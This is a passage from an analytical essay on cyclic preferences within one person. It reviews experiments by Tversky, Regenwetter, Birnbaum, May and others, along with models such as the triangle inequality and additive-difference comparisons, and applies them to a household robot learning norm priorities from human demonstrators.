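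She holds each of the orders ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time, so she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 2/3 each. These are the same rankings as those of the three people in the flat, but here one person holds them at different times. Taking the majority of one person's answers can create a Condorcet cycle just as taking the majority of a group's can.

The **triangle inequality** allows for such changes. It requires that

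P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

and the same for the reverse cycle. The limit is the same as for cyclic majorities earlier, because a single order contains at most two of the three priorities. The adviser's probabilities add up to exactly two, so she satisfies the condition. A second adviser in the example chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time. He meets weak stochastic transitivity, but his total is 2.1, so no mixture of orders can explain his choices. For up to five options, any set of choice probabilities that satisfies all the triangle inequalities could come from some mixture of strict orders.

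Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data. Six students' raw choices broke at least one triangle inequality, but for most of them the excess was small enough to be due to chance. Only the third student's violation was clearly significant. He chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.25 one 60% of the time, the $4.25 gamble over the $4.00 one every time, and the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one 75% of the time, for a total of 2.35. Another student's violation was borderline, with a p-value that rounded to 0.05.

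They then repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not selected. Each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in each of three sets: Tversky's gambles in current dollars, gambles with equal expected values, and gambles with prizes such as coffees or film rentals. One student broke the triangle inequalities significantly in both money sets, and nobody did in the third. An insensitive test does not explain why there were so few violations, because in simulations the test detected 77% of 1,000 randomly chosen sets of probabilities that no mixture of orders could produce.

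The same experiment shows that a count of circular triads reveals little. Twenty rounds of choices among five gambles contain 200 triads. The student with the significant violations had 29 circular triads in one set and 46 in the other. Another student had 55, more than the average of 50 for choices made by coin toss, and still passed the test.

### Separating errors from changes of mind

Passing the triangle test shows that shifting orders could explain a person's choices. It doesn't show that they do. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, compares people who answer three questions in each of 100 rounds. Two of his cases have almost identical totals:

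| Answers in a round | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Order ABC | 33 | 0 |
| Order CAB | 33 | 0 |
| Order BCA | 34 | 0 |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Reverse cycle | 0 | 34 |
| **Share choosing A over B** | 66% | 66% |
| **Share choosing B over C** | 67% | 66% |
| **Share choosing C over A** | 67% | 66% |

The first person is consistent in every round and the second in none, but both satisfy the triangle inequality. One can tell them apart only by looking at which answers each person gave in the same round. Tversky's data no longer exist in a form that allows this check.

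Birnbaum's other main objection is that Regenwetter and colleagues' test assumes each answer is independent of the others, as if the person drew a new order for every question. Someone who draws afresh each time from ABC, BCA and CAB will give a circular triad with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3, which is more often than a coin-tosser would, even though each of her answers follows a consistent order. She would never give one if she kept the same order for a whole round.

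People seem to keep their preferences for a while. Birnbaum compared rounds of Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment and found that choices tended to be more alike in rounds close together in time than in rounds far apart. This was true of 15 of the 18 students, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

His alternative is the **true-and-error model**. Within a round, a person has a fixed set of true preferences, which may be an order or a cycle. She then makes independent errors, with a separate error rate for each pair. Between rounds her true preferences may change. To estimate the error rates, the experimenter asks every question twice in the same round. A person gives two different answers if she errs on exactly one of the two occasions, which has probability

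2e(1 − e)

If she contradicts herself 18% of the time on a pair, her error rate on that pair is 10%. This holds whether or not her preferences are transitive.

The expression is exactly twice the rate of circular triads that we derived above. A designer who has asked each question twice can therefore make a quick check. If all pairs are about equally hard and the person has a fixed order, the share of circular triads should be about half the share of contradictory answers. When the pairs differ, the designer should instead use the separate error rates e₁ for A and B, e₂ for B and C, and e₃ for A and C, which give a cycle with probability

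(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)e₃ + e₁e₂(1 − e₃)

Birnbaum tested the model on an earlier experiment of his, in which 327 people chose twice between each pair of five gambles similar to Tversky's. The model fitted all ten pairs, with error rates between 4% and 13%, whereas the assumption that repeated answers are independent failed badly on every pair. Error rates were 4% or less among the 183 people who contradicted themselves at most once, and ranged from 9% to 32% among the others. For one triad of gambles, only an estimated 1% of people had truly cyclic preferences.

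So Birnbaum rejects Regenwetter and colleagues' method but largely shares their conclusion. But he thinks the cycles of a few of Tversky's students may have been real, and he points to a student in the newer experiment who passed the triangle test. This student preferred the higher payoff in 80% to 90% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but in only 20% of choices between the two ends of a chain of four. The full cycle appeared in 12 of 20 rounds. Because there were five possible chains of four gambles, Birnbaum leaves open whether this was more than luck.

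The model also has a weakness, because a person can change her mind in the middle of a round. Birnbaum acknowledges this and suggests estimating from the data when the change happened, but with few answers, several estimates may fit equally well.

### Using response times

The triangle inequality can also fail for someone with a fixed order. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, give the example of a person who always prefers x to y and y to z. She errs 5% of the time on each of these two pairs but 25% of the time on x and z. Her total is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15, which is above the limit although her preferences are neither cyclic nor changing. They conclude that choices alone are not enough to identify a cyclic preference, so they also use the time each answer takes.

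Their method relies on the well-established findings that people answer easy questions faster than hard ones and make fewer errors on them. Errors should therefore tend to be slow. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues infer that a person prefers x to y if, for every time limit t, she chose x within t at least as often as she chose y within t. If x is ahead overall but most of the very fast answers were for y, they draw no conclusion. If they infer that someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, with at least one of these preferences strict, they count this as a genuine cycle. They prove that no ordinary utility scale with random noise could produce such data, even if the noise differs from pair to pair, provided it averages to zero and stronger preferences give faster answers.

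They applied the method to two existing experiments with gambles, one with 60 people and one with 30. It settled 57% of the pairs in the first and 77% in the second. Among the possible cycles in which it settled every pair, an average of 19% per person were genuine by this definition in the first experiment (range 2% to 40%) and 14% in the second (range 0% to 50%).

These figures are far higher than Birnbaum's 1%, but there are two reasons to doubt that they settle the dispute. The first is sampling error. The theorem concerns a person's true choice frequencies and response times, but the second experiment estimates them from about 20 answers per pair. In one of the cycles that the method identified, a participant chose a 35% chance of $450 over a 41% chance of $400 in 60% of trials, or about 12 of 20. A fair coin flipped 20 times has about a one in four chance of landing heads at least 12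 times. If many pairs are close to even, chance will determine which option in each pair comes out ahead, and when these preferences are random, a quarter of triads are circular on average.

The other reason concerns people whose order changes. Suppose that the adviser takes the same time to answer wherever she has been teaching. At every time limit, A is ahead of B by two to one, as is B of C and C of A, so the method finds a genuine cycle, although she is only going to the nearest place. The method would avoid this mistake if her preferences added up like distances on a line, so that the first place in her order beat the last by more than it beat the second. She chooses B over A only when her order is BCA, with B first and A last, so these answers would be her fastest and the method would draw no conclusion. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues build this additive structure into what they count as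 a transitive model, but nobody has shown that people's priorities among norms have it.

### How many people have cyclic preferences?

More recent work has not produced a consensus. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications. They fitted two models of how people compare gambles attribute by attribute, both of which can produce cycles. For two thirds of the participants about whom the models made predictions, a version that breaks weak stochastic transitivity fitted well and better than the alternatives. They also review earlier analyses that used Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data. The results depend heavily on the test:

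| Participants | Test | Evidence against the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's eight selected students | Weak stochastic transitivity, original test | 5 people |
| The same eight | Weak stochastic transitivity, corrected in 1985 | 1 person |
| The same eight | Weak stochastic transitivity, later and more accurate methods | 3 people |
| The same eight | Weak stochastic transitivity, Bayes factors | 6 people |
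| The same eight | Triangle inequality, Regenwetter and colleagues | 1 person, and 1 borderline |
| The same eight | Triangle inequality, Bayes factors | 3 people |
| 18 unselected students | Triangle inequality, Regenwetter and colleagues | 1 person |
| Four replications of Tversky | Weak stochastic transitivity, Bayes factors | over 20% |
| Four replications of Tversky | Triangle inequality, Bayes factors | about 25% |
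| 327 people | True-and-error model, one triad | about 1% |

The higher figures should be discounted somewhat. In their Bayesian analyses of the replications, Ranyard and colleagues call evidence strong when the unrestricted model predicts the data a little over three times as well as the transitive one, which is a lenient standard. One of the four replications had also selected its participants. And a person can break either condition without having a cyclic preference, as the examples of the adviser and of unequal errors show.

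A small minority of people probably do have cyclic preferences among such gambles. These experiments used options that psychologists had designed to produce cycles, and none used norms. A designer could argue that people will be more consistent about norms, because they have thought harder about privacy than about a 7/24 chance of $5.00, or less consistent, because norms are harder to compare than sums of money. Until someone runs the experiment with norms, error is the better first guess when a single cycle turns up.

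### What data a learner needs

A rough calculation shows how much repetition helps. Suppose that 1% of people have a truly cyclic preference on a given triad, as in Birnbaum's estimate, and that everyone errs 10% of the time on each pair. A person with a cyclic preference shows a cycle with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73, and a person with a fixed order shows one with probability 0.09. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an observed cycle is genuine is

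(0.01 × 0.73) / (0.01 × 0.73 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 8%

If she gives the same three answers in a second round, the probability that her cycle is genuine rises to about 45%, and after a third such round it rises to 88%. If 20% of people had cyclic preferences, a single observed cycle would have a 67% probability of being genuine, so the disagreement about how common these preferences are matters in practice. Either way, the designer only needs to repeat the triads that produced a cycle.

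The calculation assumes that the person's true preferences don't change. Someone who moved among three orders from one question to the next would also repeat a cycle fairly often. The designer should therefore ask a triad's three questions close together and record which answers belong to the same round, not just the totals. A few unrelated questions in between make it harder for people to copy their earlier answers, but Birnbaum points out that neither three nor 75 such questions can guarantee that the answers are independent.

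Letting people say that they have no preference also helps. Tversky's students had to choose one gamble from every pair, and Regenwetter and colleagues warn that forcing a choice can create artificial cycles. A resident who doesn't care whether the robot makes noise or finishes late will answer more or less at random if she has to pick one, and random answers produce more circular triads than anything except shifting orders.

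Testing for random error is harder when norms are learned from behaviour. In a home, the same two norms rarely conflict twice with the same severity, and a triad requires three such conflicts. If each has occurred only once, no analysis of the record can distinguish a slip from a change of mind or a cyclic preference. When a conflict does recur, the algorithm has to use the repetition, but Kasenberg and Scheutz's 2018 method ignores how often the demonstrator took each action. A robot that has seen a possible cycle would do better to describe the three conflicts to the demonstrator and ask, more than once, what she would want it to do.

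## Cyclic choices by one person: weighing several attributes

If the robot repeatedly asks a demonstrator about the same three conflicts and her answers form the same cycle every time, carelessness and changes of mind are poor explanations. She may be comparing the options on several attributes, using a method that is regular but doesn't produce a ranking.

### Attributes as voters

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, reported the classic experiment. Kenneth May, who also proved the theorem on majority rule mentioned earlier, asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, one pair at a time:

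| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| Y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| Z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

X is ahead of Y on intelligence and wealth, Y is ahead of Z on intelligence and looks, and Z is ahead of X on looks and wealth. A student who always picks the partner who is ahead on two of the three attributes will therefore choose in a circle. Seventeen students (27%) chose in this circle, and nobody chose in the opposite one. Of the others, 21 ranked the partners XYZ, which is the order of intelligence, and 12 ranked them YZX, the order of looks. Seven chose YXZ, four ZYX and one XZY. Nobody followed the order of wealth, ZXY.

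May treated each attribute as a voter within one person. The partners rank XYZ on intelligence, YZX on looks and ZXY on wealth, the same pattern as the rankings of the three people in the flat. Each attribute gives a consistent order, but following the majority of attributes produces a cycle. He concluded that utility theory, which gives every option a single value, often fails to describe people's preferences even approximately.

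His data don't support such a strong conclusion. Of the students, 38 preferred X to Y and Y to Z. Between X and Z, 21 of them chose X and 17 chose Z, which is about what we would expect if they had all found the two hard to compare and guessed. With only one answer per pair, we can't tell a guess from a stable cycle. Tversky later listed the experiment among those that had found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity.

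Wang, He and He (2021), in *Transitive mate preferences*, had people choose repeatedly between potential partners for both short and long relationships. They rarely chose in cycles. The strictest transitive model fitted best. In that model, someone who usually chooses A over B and B over C will choose A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices. May designed the three potential partners in his study to produce a cycle, so his 27% is not an estimate of how common cycles are.

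### Ignoring small differences

The same methods can produce cycles among norms. Suppose the robot has to break one of the three norms from the flat: P (stay out of occupied rooms), N (no noise at night) or F (finish on time). The violations differ in severity, duration and the number of people affected:

| Norm broken | Severity (out of 10) | Duration | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 10 minutes | 2 |
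| N | 5 | 30 minutes | 1 |
| F | 4 | 20 minutes | 3 |

When two norms conflict, the demonstrator keeps the one whose violation seems worse to her. If she decides by counting attributes, she keeps P over N, N over F, and F over P. Her choices are circular even though the three violations are the same in every comparison. In an earlier example, the cycle arose because how long each norm was broken changed from one conflict to the next.

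Another method is the **lexicographic semiorder**, which Tversky used to design his gambles. The person looks at the most important attribute first and moves on to the next if the difference is too small to matter. Suppose that our demonstrator goes through the attributes as follows:

1. If the severities differ by more than one point, she keeps the norm with the more severe violation.
2. Otherwise, if the numbers of people differ by more than one, she keeps the norm whose violation affects more people.
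3. Otherwise, she keeps the norm whose violation lasts longer.

P and F differ by two points on severity, so she keeps P. N and F are only one point apart on severity, but breaking F affects two more people, so she keeps F. P and N are close on both severity and people, so she goes by duration and keeps N. This gives P over F, F over N and N over P, the reverse of the cycle she would get by counting attributes.

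The method is reasonable when measurements are imprecise. Tversky gives the example of an employer who cares most about intelligence. If two candidates' IQ scores differ by less than three points, the employer ignores the difference, because the test isn't accurate enough, and hires the more experienced candidate.

A lexicographic semiorder can produce a cycle only if small differences add up to a large one. For example, severities of 6 and 5 are close, and so are 5 and 4, but 6 and 4 are not. If the thresholds are zero, or if the values on each attribute fall into well-separated clusters, this cannot happen, so the choices are transitive.

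With only one attribute, strict preferences are transitive whatever the threshold, but indifference is not. Someone who judged by severity alone would be indifferent between P and N and between N and F, yet keep P rather than F. *Intransitive Individual Indifference and Transitive Majorities* (Fishburn, 1970) extended known conditions for transitive majorities to groups of people whose indifference is intransitive in this way.

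### Adding up differences

Both methods ignore some of the information. Tversky showed that cycles can also arise when a person uses all of it. In his **additive-difference model**, she compares two options on each attribute, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. In our case, she keeps norm x rather than norm y if

φ₁(x₁ − y₁) + φ₂(x₂ − y₂) + φ₃(x₃ − y₃) > 0

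Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ measure how bad breaking x is in terms of severity, duration and number of people affected. Each φ is an increasing function that determines how much a difference of a given size counts. Reversing a difference changes only the sign of its contribution.

If we measure duration in units of ten minutes, the three violations are (6, 1, 2) for P, (5, 3, 1) for N and (4, 2, 3) for F. Each set of numbers adds up to nine. The next table adds up the differences as they are, then after taking the square root of their size, then after squaring it:

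| Comparison | Differences | Plain sum | Sum of square roots | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P against N | 1, −2, 1 | 0 | 0.59 | −2 |
| N against F | 1, 1, −2 | 0 | 0.59 | −2 |
| F against P | −2, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.59 | −2 |

With plain sums, all three norms tie. With square roots, two small differences outweigh one difference twice as large, which gives the same cycle as counting attributes. With squares, the one large difference outweighs the two small ones, which gives the same reverse cycle as thresholds. The demonstrator considers every attribute and makes no arithmetical errors, yet her choices are cyclic under two of the three methods.

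Tversky proved exactly when this model is transitive:

- With one attribute, it always is.
- With two attributes, it is transitive if and only if the two functions have the same shape after a change of units, so that φ₁(d) = φ₂(t·d) for some fixed positive t.
- With three or more attributes, it is transitive if and only if every function is linear, meaning that a difference twice as large always counts twice as much.

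The proof relies on the requirement that two balanced trades in a row make another balanced trade. With two attributes and functions of the same shape, this holds because there is a fixed exchange rate, such as one point of severity for ten minutes. With three attributes and square roots, it can fail. Counting ten minutes as one unit, four points of severity balance ten minutes plus one person, because √4 = √1 + √1, and one point balances ten minutes, because √1 = √1. Together, five points should balance 20 minutes plus one person, but √5 is about 2.24 and √2 + 1 is about 2.41.

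If all the functions are linear, each violation has a total score of its own, and the model reduces to a weighted sum like that of Kasenberg and Scheutz. Otherwise, with three attributes, transitivity must fail for some possible violations, though not necessarily for the ones a robot meets. For example, if the noise lasted 20 minutes instead of 30, the square-root method would rank the norms in the order F, P, N.

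Tversky thought that people often compare attribute by attribute because it is easier. Most people can say which of two noises lasts longer, but find it harder to combine the loudness, length and reach of one noise into a single score. He also suggested that people are more likely to score each option as a whole when they see one option at a time, and to compare attributes when they see one attribute at a time. A designer who wants consistent answers could therefore describe each option completely before describing the next.

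In a second experiment, 15 students whom Tversky had selected for this pattern chose between college applicants with scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skill. About 31% of their triads were circular, compared with 20% expected under the best-fitting transitive probabilities and 30% under a lexicographic semiorder. Tversky doubted that such choices were irrational. He thought the method approximates people's real preferences well and fails mainly in cases designed to exploit it.

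### Evidence from moral choices

These experiments concern partners, gambles and college places. A much larger study of moral choices found them highly consistent. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 American adults how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and so save soldiers on both sides. In one version, the country could sacrifice up to four million civilians, and each civilian death would save 1.5 soldiers. Participants chose how many civilians to sacrifice, if any.

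Everyone answered 21 scenarios, in which the number of soldiers saved per civilian sacrificed ranged from 1.17 to 7. In the baseline story, the soldiers were conscripts and the civilians opposed the war. Participants then answered the same scenarios with one change to the story, so that either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. The design deliberately let people compromise by sacrificing some civilians but not all, and 71% did so at least once.

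The test of consistency was the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Each choice reveals that the participant thinks the chosen outcome at least as right as the others she could have had, and these judgments can be linked into chains. She violates the axiom if a chain implies that x is at least as right as y while another choice implies that y is more right than x. With 21 scenarios, a person can commit up to 152 violations. The results for the baseline story were:

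| Participants or simulated agents | No violations | Median number of violations |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 0 |
| Participants who made at least one compromise | 59% | 0 |
| Consistent agents with one random slip | 39% | 1 |
| Agents that copy the average response to each scenario, but otherwise choose at random | about 0% | 45 |
| Agents that choose entirely at random | about 1% or less | 61 |

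This is strong evidence that most people can make moral trade-offs consistently, but it is weaker evidence about norms. The scenarios involved only two attributes, civilians spared and soldiers saved, and both are numbers of lives. By Tversky's theorem, choices are transitive under much broader conditions with two attributes than with three, and people are more likely to treat differences in two attributes alike when both have the same units.

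Consistency also doesn't prove that people weighed anything. Always choosing the midpoint between the two extremes would produce consistent compromises, apart from the effects of rounding, although Guzmán and colleagues claim that no inflexible rule can. The midpoint maximises the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved, so someone who always picks it behaves as if she were maximising that product. Not everybody can have followed this rule, because the average share of soldiers saved rose as each civilian death saved more soldiers.

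The study has also started an argument about Joshua Greene's psychological theory, in which an emotional reaction rules out harming people while slower reasoning weighs the consequences. Greene replied that his theory allows for compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that it still can't explain why the compromises were so consistent. A designer can leave this question open, since the robot's design depends only on whether the choices are consistent with one another.

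The change of story matters more to a designer. A model of the average answers divided the weight between civilian and soldier lives. Civilian lives had a weight of 0.61 when neither group was willing, 0.49 when the civilians supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. Most participants who changed their answers were consistent within each story, so a learner that pooled the two stories would wrongly find their answers contradictory.

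*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) used more attributes in a study of kidney allocation. It analysed data from 15 people who chose between patients described by four features and 40 people who chose between patients described by five. The features included life expectancy gained, number of dependents and, in one group, past crimes. Each person had answered questions over ten days, leaving an average of more than 300 usable choices per person.

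The model first edits each feature, for example by treating any number of dependents above zero as the same, then adds up the results. It correctly predicted 90% of unseen choices in both groups. Ordinary logistic regression, which weights each feature in proportion to its size, predicted 90% and 89%. The main benefit was that the fitted model was easier to interpret. In one participant's fitted model, having any dependents mattered far more than how many, and life gained counted only for patients without dependents.

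These people may still have had cycles despite the model's high accuracy. Like the Bradley-Terry model, this one gives every option a single score, so any circular choices would be among the 10% it got wrong. Cousins and colleagues call one of their assumptions "weak transitivity", but together with two others it implies a single score per patient. They acknowledge that real decisions sometimes violate transitivity, and that their assumptions describe how people would ideally like to decide.

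They also tested the model on five simulated decision-makers, whose rules came from interviews about kidney allocation. One counted how many features favoured each patient, as the students in May's study whose preferences were circular may have done. The new model outperformed both logistic regression and a small neural network for every decision-maker except this one, probably because counting features can produce cycles.

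A threshold that applies to each option separately, such as whether a patient in the kidney study has any dependents, changes that option's score but cannot cause a cycle. Cycles can arise when the threshold applies to the difference between two options, as with the employer's three IQ points. A learner that detects a threshold therefore has to find out which kind it is.

### Can "worse than" itself form a cycle?

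We have treated stable cycles as by-products of convenient methods. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels go further and argue that "better than" may itself be intransitive. If so, a demonstrator with circular judgments could be right about all three pairs. Their main argument has three premises:

1. For any pain, a slightly milder pain that lasts much longer is worse.
2. A finite series of such steps leads from two years of torture to a mild headache that lasts for an immense time.
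3. Two years of torture is worse than a mild headache of any length.

If "worse than" is transitive, the first two premises imply that the headache is worse than the torture, which contradicts the third. Most people find all three premises plausible. Temkin and Rachels conclude that we should give up transitivity.

Temkin explains the cycles by arguing that different considerations matter in different comparisons. Duration matters most when we compare two similar pains, but intensity matters most when we compare torture with a headache. He contrasts this with the view that an outcome's value depends only on its own features. That view resembles giving each option a score, while Temkin's resembles adding up the differences between options.

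Tversky described a similar chain in a car showroom. A customer plans to buy the basic model for $2,089. He accepts power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each adds little to the price, and ends up with a car that costs $2,593. He then realises he would rather have the basic model than pay $504 for all the extras. Many people would say he misjudged at least one of the extras. Temkin and Rachels hold that in the case of pain, the chain need not involve any misjudgment.

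John Broome replies that comparatives are transitive by definition. If A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C, and the same goes for "better than". This settles how to use the phrase but leaves open what to do. Temkin could instead ask which outcome we have most reason to choose from each pair, and he would face the same puzzle.

A stronger reply denies that the first premise holds at every step. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve made a reply of this kind in 2003, and a simple formula shows how it works. Suppose that a pain of intensity k, from 1 to 10, that lasts t years has a badness of

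10k × t/(t + 1)

At a given intensity, a longer pain is always worse, but no pain of intensity k can reach a badness of 10k. Two years at intensity 10 have a badness of 66.7. Three years at intensity 9 are slightly worse, at 67.5, six years at intensity 8 are worse again, at 68.6, and 50 years at intensity 7 are worse still. But no length of time at intensity 6 can reach 60. The first premise therefore holds for three steps and fails at the fourth, and "worse than" remains transitive.

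With smaller steps, the two pains at the point of failure would be almost equally bad, so it is not surprising that nobody can identify that point. Similarly, removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, although removing enough of them does.

Temkin can object that at every step the longer pain seems much worse, not just slightly worse. The dispute then depends on how far we trust such judgments about lengths of time that nobody can imagine. We have good reason to distrust them, and the reply requires us to reject only a few, whereas Temkin and Rachels have to give up a principle that most of our reasoning about value relies on.

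If the long chain increases the number of people instead of the duration, however, a limit on badness means that, once enough people suffer, harm to millions more adds almost nothing. Many people will find that harder to accept than a limit on how bad one person's headache can become.

A household robot will never face durations or numbers like these, so its designer doesn't have to settle the dispute. The money pump described earlier is a reason to stop the robot from acting on a cycle one pair at a time, even if Temkin and Rachels are right.

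### Treating the cause

What a learner should do with one person's cycle depends on where the cycle came from.

If the cause is random error, the learner should ask again and keep the most likely order. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, had people answer each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Residents would not answer a vacuum cleaner's questions that many times, but repeating the three questions that produced the cycle is often enough, as the calculation in the previous section showed.

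If the person's opinions shift, averaging makes things worse because it can create a cycle she never held, as it did with the student's adviser. The learner should record how often she holds each order and look for what predicts the change. If it can tell where the adviser has been teaching, it can use her order for that day. If it finds no pattern, it can treat the frequencies as probabilities and choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

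If the cycle is stable, the learner should model the attributes, because a record of P over N, N over F and F over P is useful only when exactly these violations recur. The learner can estimate how much each difference counts by asking about conflicts that differ in one attribute at a time. In our example, suppose the demonstrator raises the size of each difference to the same power a. The total for each comparison is then 2 − 2ᵃ, so her choices form one cycle if a is below one and the reverse cycle if it is above one. The learner can also predict that her cycle will disappear if the noise lasts only 20 minutes.

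When fitted to few answers, a flexible model of this kind can easily show a stable cycle where there is only noise. Using a simpler version, such as the one Ranyard and Taylor derive from Tversky's model in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reduces this risk, as does testing the model on choices not used to fit it.

Even an accurate model of her pairwise choices doesn't settle what the robot should do when all three options are available, so the robot should ask her to choose among all three. It could also point out the cycle to her. Tversky mentions evidence that people tend to revise their circular choices when they notice them. Her revised answer has more authority than a repair by the designer, provided the robot hasn't pressured her. But Nurmi argues in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* that such preferences often make intuitive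 sense, so some people may reasonably decline to revise theirs.

### Repairing one person before counting the group

When a designer has several demonstrators, turning each person's answers into a ranking before combining them can give a different result from combining the answers first. Suppose one demonstrator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a second ranks the norms BCA, and a third ranks them CAB.

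If we count the answers as they stand, A beats B by two to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by three to zero. The margins of this cycle sum to five, but three consistent people can produce a sum of at most three, so at least one person's answers must be circular.

The designer can repair the first demonstrator's answers by reversing any one of them:

| Answer reversed | Her repaired ranking | Group majorities after the repair |
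|---|---|---|
| C over A | ABC | still a cycle, with every majority two to one |
| A over B | BCA | BCA |
| B over C | CAB | CAB |

Each repair changes only one answer, so her own choices give no reason to prefer one repair over another. The designer effectively picks the group's ranking by deciding which answer to treat as a mistake.

The repair to ABC is the worst of the three. All three demonstrators put C above A, but after this repair ABC, which puts A above C, ties with BCA and CAB as a Kemeny ranking. If the designer applies Kemeny's rule to the original answers instead, only BCA and CAB tie, because each overrules a margin of one, while ABC would overrule a margin of three. Slater's rule gives a three-way tie even without a repair, because it is guaranteed to respect unanimous priorities only when everyone has a consistent ranking.

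Designers usually don't need to make each person's answers consistent before combining them. Kemeny's rule, Slater's rule and maximal lotteries all work from pairwise counts, so they can use circular answers directly. If the first demonstrator's opinions shift equally among ABC, BCA and CAB, the designer can give each order a third of her vote. The margins become 1/3, 1/3 and 7/3, and BCA and CAB again tie under Kemeny's rule. If she made a mistake, she should correct it herself.

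May's data show how much can depend on this choice. His 62 students preferred X to Y by 39 to 23, Y to Z by 57 to 5, and Z to X by 33 to 29, so the group's preferences formed the same cycle as those of the 17 circular students. The group's Kemeny ranking depends on how we treat those 17:

| Treatment of the 17 circular students | Group majorities | Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Count their answers as given | cycle | XYZ |
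| Leave them out | YXZ | YXZ |
| Repair all of them to XYZ | XYZ | XYZ |
| Repair all of them to YZX | YZX | YZX |
| Repair all of them to ZXY | cycle | XYZ |

Leaving out the inconsistent students removes the cycle and moves Y from second place to first. The remaining 45 students prefer Y to X by 23 to 22, so exclusion is less neutral than it looks. A designer who plans to discard inconsistent demonstrators as unreliable should compute the ranking with and without them, and question those demonstrators again if the results differ.
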